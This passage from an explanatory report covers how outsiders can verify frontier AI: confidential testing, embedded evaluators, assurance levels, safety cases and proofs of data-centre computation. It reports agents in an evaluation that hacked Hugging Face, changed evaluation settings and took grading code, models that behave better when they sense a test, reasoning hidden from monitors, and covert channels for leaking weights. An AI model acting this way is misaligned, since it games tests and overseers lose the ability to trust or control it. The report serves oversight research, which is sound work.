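Size is another obstacle because the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between enclaves could leak information about a model. The enclave slows the computation by less than 5%. According to both pilot reports, the slow part is getting people to agree, which by 2026 meant legal contracts and code review. NIST, the US standards agency, is also using OpenMined's software for evaluations that should inform voluntary standards.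 Even a perfect confidential test covers only the weights in the enclave, so showing that users later get the same model requires separate checks on the data centre.

### What deeper access adds

An enclave can hide the questions, but a tester with black-box access still learns only how the model answers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they examined deception and abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work.

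The next step is to let testers read a model's raw chain of thought, which can sometimes show whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it didn't try. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, this access for their most capable internal models. METR used it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies.

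A tester can also examine the numbers that pass through the model while it computes, called *activations*. Researchers look in them for signs of an idea, such as "this is a test", or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would give auditors some of this access inside an enclave. The enclave would restrict and monitor everything they took out. In principle, a developer could then allow much more thorough testing without handing over the weights.

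Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) against relying on tests of the finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, when a company is already using the model internally. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. The paper concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

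### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the team has six members, who get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

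OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it reserves the right to redact confidential information and request publication delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of several assessments. Two of the assessors published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

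| Assessor and company | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a test of its monitoring is planned | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for delay |
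| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, even of key evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models used only internally |
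| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

These terms leave the companies with considerable control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because it hides from the public the stage of development that Apollo Research considers most important.

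Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

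METR's first report since moving into Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing.

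A reader learns what METR concluded and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is redacted, but can't retrace the argument. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Seth and Sankarapu call this weakness fragility, since no independent party can repeat the check.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence as well as its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove those examiners. METR's main power is publicity, because people would notice and draw conclusions if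 Anthropic cut off its access. That gives Anthropic a reason to cooperate, though perhaps not when a finding would hurt it more than the scandal of ending METR's access.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that auditors questioned a model through a public interface for a week or that they worked inside the company for years. In January 2026, AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to let readers tell such audits apart.

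At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. If they find no problem, an outsider can conclude that the system probably behaves as described, provided the company gave the auditors honest information. AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word, so an outsider can draw firmer conclusions about the company's practices as well as its product. AAL-4, the level two rival states would want, means continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

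By this standard, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI fall well short of the top. The companies choose the evaluators and decide what most of them may see, which is acceptable only if the companies are basically honest. The double-blind pilot better protects the secrecy of an audit's questions, but it doesn't make the developer's other claims easier to check.

### What a passed test leaves open

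Even with full access and an honest company, a good result can mislead, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But if users send 100,000 such requests a month, a rate just under 1% still means almost 1,000 harmful answers. Attackers also don't behave like a random sample, because they rephrase a request until something works.

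A test of dangerous abilities can also underestimate them if the tester lacks skill or time. A model that fails a hacking task on its own may succeed with better tools or more attempts, so its score is only a lower limit on what it can do.

Another problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, and the experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. More realistic tests help, and so does examining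 records of real use, which is another reason to put evaluators inside the company.

Test results also become outdated when a model is retrained or the system around it changes. A company can make the system more dangerous without changing the model's weights, and so without changing their fingerprint, by connecting it to the internet, giving it new tools or switching off a monitor that was running during the test. Auditors therefore have to record the whole setup around the model and specify which changes would require a new audit.

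The system being tested may interfere with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's "AI #195", on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

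Most verification schemes are designed to catch a cheating developer, but here the developer wanted an honest result and its own agents tampered with the settings that determined it. The machine might then sign a genuine log of a worthless score. The scoring system therefore needs to run on separate computers that the agents can't reach, and someone has to check afterwards that its settings are unchanged. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because if a model altered its test software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But their attestation records software as it loads, so catching a later change would require measuring the software repeatedly during the test.

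Anthropic has had the same kind of problem as OpenAI. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two incidents involving Anthropic's own models partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Evaluators can't assume that a test environment will contain a model, because this safeguard has already failed.

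### Safety cases

No single test is enough, so developers and auditors need a way to combine many pieces of evidence. One way to do this is a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue that they are unable to cause a catastrophe and have to rely on the other arguments, which are harder to test.

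Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has much the same structure. Its overall question is whether a model might secretly subvert its developers, and it will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Laying out the argument like this shows that a clean record of internal use means little unless the monitors work. Suppose a model attempted subversion ten times and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. They would miss all ten only 1 time in 1,024, so a clean record would be strong evidence that nothing happened. But if the model had learned to keep such plans out of its written reasoning, the monitors could miss all ten for that one reason, and a clean record would be almost no evidence. The claim that the monitors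 work therefore needs the most rigorous testing. Similarly, three tests may provide little more evidence than one if the model can recognise them all as tests.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around this method, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Because the developer writes the argument and has a strong incentive to make it persuasive, the argument's value depends on whether a critic can examine the evidence.

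An early example suggests that such criticism can work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the report did not adequately support its argument. It then updated its review to account for changes it expected in Anthropic's public version of the report. METR published both versions of the review, with an appendix on how they differ, so outsiders can see where the argument had been weak without having access to the model.

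## How can outsiders check what a data centre says it computed?

Testing a model does little to show compliance if the data centre then runs a different one. A verifier can't watch every computation, because a large site may answer billions of requests a day, most of them private. Most designs for checking such a site therefore combine commitments with spot checks. The data centre commits to a record of its chips' inputs and outputs, and only afterwards learns which records the verifier has picked. Trusted computers then rerun those few computations and compare the outputs. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people have long used this method to audit outsourced computing. AI chips complicate it because two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results.

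### One request, from cable to verdict

Cankaya's working paper describes how such a system, which so far exists only as a design, would handle a single request. A user's question reaches the data centre over a cable with a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing along it. The question arrives in a long stream of bytes, mixed with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group. It doesn't interpret the contents, which keeps it simple. The answer leaves over the same cable, and the tap hashes that too.

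Only the hashes go to the verifier. A glass splitter sends the same signal to the prover, who recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover keeps the plain records and writes a *manifest*, a list of claims about them, such as which run of hashes covers the answer to a given request.

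The verifier can challenge any of these hashes later. The prover must then bring the matching records into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, along with the model and the technical details needed to repeat the run. In the facility, computers trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party each do the same work:

1. They hash the records and compare the results with the hashes that the verifier already holds.
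2. They reassemble the packets and check the contents against the manifest.
3. They run the declared model on the question again and compare its answer with the recorded one.
4. They check the request against the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer served a banned purpose.
5. They compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree.

The facility outputs, in effect, a yes or a no, in a format both sides have agreed in advance. If a check fails, it might also output the hashes of the suspicious records, so that investigators know where to look.

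If the prover can't produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed the challenge. If the recomputed answer is different, the parties start the agreed investigation. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility. Even a withheld verdict can leak one bit to the outside, because the verifier could program its computer to disagree. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such disagreements they will tolerate.

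Recording first and judging later lets the verifier recheck old records with better screening software, so a cheat has to fool future programs too. But the prover has to store the records, or remain able to reproduce them, for as long as the agreement requires. The check for banned purposes is also less reliable than the others because it calls for judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors, but a prover could plant text in the records that manipulates the models.

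### How many records does the verifier need to check?

Let *p* be the probability that the verifier checks any given record, and *k* the number of false records. One false record escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the verifier checks one record in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), it will almost certainly miss a single false record. If there are 1,000 false records, it has about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and the chance rises to 99% at about 4,600. The formula assumes that the prover can't predict the sample and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, *p* is effectively halved.

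The same calculation works with shares, as it did for the 300 dangerous requests in a safety test. If a share *f* of all records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, gives the rule of thumb that after *n* clean checks, the verifier can be 95% sure that the false share is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean checks, for example, that limit is 0.03%.

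This is encouraging for rules about large-scale computing, but random sampling is much worse at detecting rare misuse than secret training, unless the verifier can use something in the manifest to decide where to look. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the prover falsifies 0.1% of the records, which is still 17 million requests, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching it. If the prover needs only 1,000 forbidden answers, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.02% chance of finding one. To raise that chance to 63%, the verifier would have to check 17 million requests a day.

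A verifier can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Cankaya assumes a *covert adversary*, one that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a prover has no reason to cheat when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. The chance of being caught also grows with each false record. If the probability of detecting any one of them is *p* = 0.001, a prover that falsifies 1,000 records a month has a 37% chance of going undetected for the first month, but less than one chance in 100,000 of going undetected for a year.

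### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

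These differences are tiny, but they can change a whole answer. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible token. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

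A dishonest prover can exploit a verifier that tolerates such mismatches. Wherever two tokens would both pass the check, the prover can choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, hiding a message inside ordinary answers. It could smuggle out a model's weights or the results of undeclared work this way. It might also modify its software to make room for extra jobs and blame the changed results on rounding.

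### Matching answers closely or exactly

DiFR accepts that runs differ and measures by how much. Chatbots usually add some randomness to the choice of each token, using random numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a *seed*. If the prover declares the seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers. It then feeds the recorded question and answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than writing the answer again. At each position, it calculates

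δ = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*꜀ + *T g*꜀).

Here *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number added to it, and *T*, the temperature, sets the strength of the randomness. The label v marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and c marks the one the prover claims.

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If the verifier's copy gives "London" a total of 5.39 and "Paris" 5.31, but the prover reported "Paris", δ is 0.08. Rounding could cause a gap that small, so the verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range found in honest runs.

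In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a version with its weights compressed to four bits each. Small changes were harder to detect when the prover and verifier used different chips. For one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the variation an honest prover would produce.

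A second version of DiFR compares compact fingerprints of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. But it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could run any text through the right model and hand over genuine fingerprints.

Customers can already use the token method on models with published weights, since they can run a trusted copy themselves. This could help countries that buy AI services but have no power to inspect the supplier. They have some reason to check. In tests of companies serving the Chinese model Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools.

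Rivals would prefer an exact match, which leaves no freedom to hide anything. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this is possible without slowing the chips. Cankaya ran various open models on rented Nvidia chips with two standard software packages. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same, even on different cards of the same type. The only real randomness came from routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive, and only some compressed models used these. Otherwise, the prover needs to record just five things:

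- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the chips divide the work
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the data centre either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on one attention block (a part that relates tokens to one another) of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million numbers compared. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 average-length requests a day to a model using 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors without imitating the rounding, or at least thirty with it.

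Exact matching can even reveal undeclared software or an extra request in the batch, because either may change the rounding and so the last digits of the results. But batch size made no difference to the results when the chips processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek has written software that gives the same results at any batch size, which simplifies recomputation but removes a clue to hidden work.

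Cankaya's imitation program covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and does not yet handle the *mixture-of-experts* design of most frontier models, in which each token uses only part of the network. It would also be hard to maintain, because a single unrecorded software update could make an honest prover fail. Operators would therefore have to test every change before installing it.

### The room left for hidden messages

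In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate how much data a prover could leak when matching is inexact. Even with shared seeds, a prover could hide about 0.1 bit in each token. A fleet of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and the prover controls every answer.

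The paper proposes a gateway device to block other hidden channels where a data centre connects to the outside world. Some fields in network packets can hold almost any number, so a prover could hide messages in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values. To stop either side from choosing the values, each commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information, and sends hashes of their contents to the verifier.

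A prover could still fake hardware failures and encode a message in the point where an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day at normal failure rates, so the answers remain by far the largest channel. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop that work from running or limit hidden messages coming in. The paper presents a design, and the software simulation of it handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second.

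*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much space a data centre's outputs have for results from undeclared work. The prover has to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less space remains. The parties could negotiate a limit on this space even if recomputation never reproduces the outputs exactly. The prover could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls. A zero-knowledge proof could replace both arrangements.

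### Telling training from inference without reading the code

Recomputation in a sealed facility puts the prover's most valuable secrets in the same room as the verifier's computers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and others (2026), proposes a way to rule out frontier training without revealing confidential information.

One approach limits the data and computation behind each output. A workload is *compartmentalised* if it can be divided into separate pieces that each turn a small input into a small output with limited computation. Every piece starts from the same fixed weights and code, which the prover has committed to. The verifier only needs evidence that each sampled output follows from these files and a small input, within the agreed limits, so it doesn't have to read the code.

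Inference easily fits this description. A million-token prompt is about 2 megabytes, and the answer depends only on the prompt and the fixed model. But the final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens depend on all of those tokens, a million times as much input, and take far more computation to produce than any one answer.

Disguising training as a series of small pieces would be hard for a prover, because each training step changes the weights, and the next step needs the changed weights along with other numbers that the training program keeps for each weight. For a model with a few trillion weights, this data may total 10 to 20 terabytes. The fixed files don't contain it, so it would have to count as input, and it is up to ten million times the size of the prompt. The prover would need an enormous amount of compression to close that gap. Reuter and others argue that a data centre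 couldn't pass their checks during a frontier training run even if it used an algorithm designed to evade them.

Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to reward success. Making the attempts is inference and takes up much of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could make the attempts on the 95% of its chips that are under inspection and adjust the weights on a hidden 5%, so inspectors would see only inference. The developer would eventually want to load the improved weights onto the inspected chips. A rule against changing the committed weights without approval would make that difficult, but the developer could still collect attempts from the old model.

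*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more ability from extra computing during inference. Proof that nobody is training a new model would do little to reassure a state worried about what a finished model can do with a very large amount of inference.

### Attestation by the chip

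Attestation, which protected both sides' secrets in the double-blind tests, can also provide evidence about everyday use. The chip again signs the hashes of its software with a built-in key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement can include a fresh random number from the verifier, which stops the prover from reusing an old statement.

Customers also need to know which software to expect. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes a policy for one of its Azure cloud services listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions it receives. A customer can then check that a machine has loaded an approved combination before sending it any data.

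*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists attestation, encrypted memory and restricted channels for data going in and out among the usual elements of confidential computing. Together these can protect several parties at once. In a paper on confidential computing, Anthropic distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that provides the computers, each of which may want to hide something from the others.

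The main attraction is the low computing overhead. The enclave in OpenMined's pilots slowed the computation by less than 5%. In a talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the presenter of a tool that keeps a verifiable record of a model's training, testing and use put its overhead at 10%. Nobody has to repeat a computation, and the evidence can cover every request instead of a sample.

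Scale is the first limit, because the largest models don't fit into a single enclave and training takes even more memory. Jin and colleagues note that enclaves are widely available on ordinary processors but inconsistently supported on AI chips. A chain of attested machines also has to include every machine that could alter the result. Some networks, such as Petals and Bittensor, split a single request among computers belonging to strangers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that controls tied to one jurisdiction lose their effect when each computer, perhaps in a different country, holds only a fragment of the work.

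Physical access is a greater problem between states. The prover owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory, where specialists may try to extract a signing key or interfere with a chip while it runs. If they succeed with one chip, they can sign false statements about work that the chip never did. A manufacturer under pressure from its own government could help them. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers the ideal of machines that physically cannot do anything forbidden, such as chips built to run only specific models. Such machines would not rely on a secret key, but they would not help with the general-purpose chips already in data centres.

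Even a genuine attestation doesn't show what other chips were doing, so the verifier still needs an account of the whole site.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a committed model produced a certain output without anyone else seeing the weights, even in a sealed room. The prover claims to know secret values *w* such that

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the computation, *x* the input and *y* the output. The secret values include the weights and all the intermediate results. If the question and answer are also confidential, the proof can refer to their hashes.

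Software first turns the computation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. In a common type of proof, the prover combines these into polynomials, expressions such as 3*z*² + 2*z* + 1, and commits to them. The verifier then picks a random value of *z*, and the prover shows that the two sides of the combined equation are equal at that value. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can be equal at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the verifier chooses from 2²⁵⁵ possible values, the chance that a false equation passes is less than 1 in 2²²⁵. The prover mixes in random numbers so that its replies reveal nothing about *w*.

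The security is excellent, but producing the proofs takes a huge amount of extra computing. In one informal test with very small models, proving that a model had produced a single token took over a million times as long as running the model. Proving only a sample of tokens might still make this practical. If a data centre set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. The fleet of 200,000 chips would then prove about 35,000 tokens a day, and if all the proofs passed, that would limit the false share to less than 0.01%.

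The reply to this argument is that a token depends on all the text before it, so a proof has to cover all of that text. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof could take 10,000 times as much work, which would leave the fleet with three or four proofs a day. If four checked answers all passed, that still wouldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that half the answers are false.

The time needed to prove an answer depends heavily on whether the prover proves each token separately or the whole answer at once. A single pass through the finished text covers the context and every token of the answer, so one proof can cover them all. The zkLLM system proved one pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove at this speed, but that assumes a separate proof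 for each token. Cankaya counts one proof per request, so a chip can prove about 108 requests a day.

On that basis, 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day, and a clean result would put the false share below 0.028%. The fleet spends an average of about one chip-second on each request, so a proof takes roughly 800 times as much chip time as the original work. That is a lot for one request, but proving a small sample would use only a small part of the fleet. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much chip time, but this extrapolates from measurements on models of up to 13 billion weights. Proofs for requests with much longer contexts would also take more chip time.

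Zero-knowledge proofs also have trouble with rounding. They work with exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one on the chips. A verifier could accept a close match, as in DiFR, but that would leave some room for hidden messages. Nobody has yet shown how to imitate a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof with a practical amount of computation. Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), which developers may want to keep secret. And if a programmer leaves out one of the equations the proof should check, a prover may be able to prove something false.

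| Method | What the verifier relies on | Cost on present evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a sealed facility | Its own computer in the facility, and a complete record of the traffic | Tens of server processors for 3,200 samples a day | The prover's secrets enter a room with the verifier's equipment |
| Attestation | The chip, its manufacturer and the signing key | Roughly 5–10% more computing | An owner with physical access may extract the key |
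| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics, and software without missing equations | Roughly 800 times the original work for each sampled request to a small model | Long texts, large models and exact rounding |

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility but not the taps, because without the taps an operator could submit valid proofs for harmless requests and leave out the work it wanted to hide.

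### Proofs about training

Training is harder to check than inference because it has no short, self-contained requests. The weights change at every step, and thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Cankaya would check inference by putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips. Taps for training would have to surround a much larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or handle the far heavier traffic inside it. Repeating a disputed stretch of training could also occupy an entire data centre.

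Researchers have made more progress with *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, often on a small amount of specialised data. Jin and colleagues divide a run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over three training steps, and record only the values at the edges. An enclave too small for the whole model can then recompute a single block. The values leaving one block must match those entering the next, so a prover who changes one block creates a mismatch at its edges. The recomputation allows for small rounding differences, so very small changes could still pass.

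*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about that allowance. It considers a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and worries that the company will skip some of the work or plant a hidden behaviour. Before training starts, honest runs on different chips establish how much the *gradients*, the corrections that training calculates for the weights, normally vary. The company then trains the model and commits to its intermediate results on a blockchain, a shared record that it can't later alter. It learns which stretches of training a committee will replay only after it has made that commitment. If the gradients from the replay differ from the company's by more than the normal variation, the company loses a deposit.

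In tests on language, vision and image-generating models, no attack succeeded. In one attack, the attacker knew the permitted range and tried to stay within it while changing the model's behaviour on chosen inputs. The same attack defeated each of three earlier methods in at least one setting. Checking increased the computing required by 14.3%. On one language model, keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps reduced storage by a factor of 1,996, and still no attack succeeded.

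OVIG would need major changes before rival states could use it. It assumes that most of the committee is honest, doesn't protect the training data during a dispute, and catches only cheating that shows up in the gradients. The threat of losing a deposit may deter a cloud company, but it would hardly deter a government that expects a military advantage from cheating.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to combine the proofs of individual steps into a single proof. The combined proof can also show that the run kept to agreed quotas for different kinds of data. Generating the proofs is still slow. An earlier system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model, even though the fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model.

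A frontier model needs vastly more computing than that. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) nevertheless argues that developers could prove facts about a full run for an extra 2–10% of its cost. It contrasts this with Baker and colleagues' estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The new figure is lower mostly because developers would prove only sampled parts of the run.

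Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture. During the run, its chips hash selected intermediate results, while taps hash the messages between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the developer runs it again on its own chips and feeds the results into the proof software. The software checks that the results match the earlier hashes and then verifies a random selection of the arithmetic, including the chips' actual rounding. The same method could show, without revealing the model's design, that a run had stayed below a legal limit on computing.

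The 2–10% estimate leaves out the overhead of producing the proofs. Most of the 2–10% comes from forcing the chips to give repeatable results, which added 1.6–8.2% in measurements on a 7-billion-weight model running on eight chips. For one common way of dividing a model among chips, today's repeatable settings would waste 64–89% of the communication capacity, so someone would have to write new software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems.

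The design also covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It does not yet extend to reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A developer could therefore prove how it pre-trained a model but have no comparable proof for the later training that gave the model its most dangerous abilities.

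## How could undeclared computing be found?

Proofs and recomputation cover only declared work. Undeclared work could be running in a data centre that inspectors already visit, on chips that the operator reports as idle or busy with something else. It could also be running at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Inspectors can install instruments in a known data centre, so the main difficulty there is measuring accurately enough. To find an unknown site, they have to track chips, electricity use and people.

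### Adding up the work of a known data centre

*Compute accounting* compares the work a site's chips could have done with the work its operator declares. If the verifier reruns samples of the declared jobs and finds them genuine, and those jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, little time is left for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues examine ways to do this with power meters and other sensors attached to the outside of the machines, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips.

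The simplest way is to count *chip-hours*. A power meter can show when a chip is active, but not how efficiently it is working. The share of its top speed that goes into useful operations, called its *utilisation*, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. On chips with a top speed of *s* operations an hour, a job of *C* operations needs

*H* = *C* / (*s* × *u*)

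chip-hours, where *u* is the utilisation, which the verifier has to estimate.

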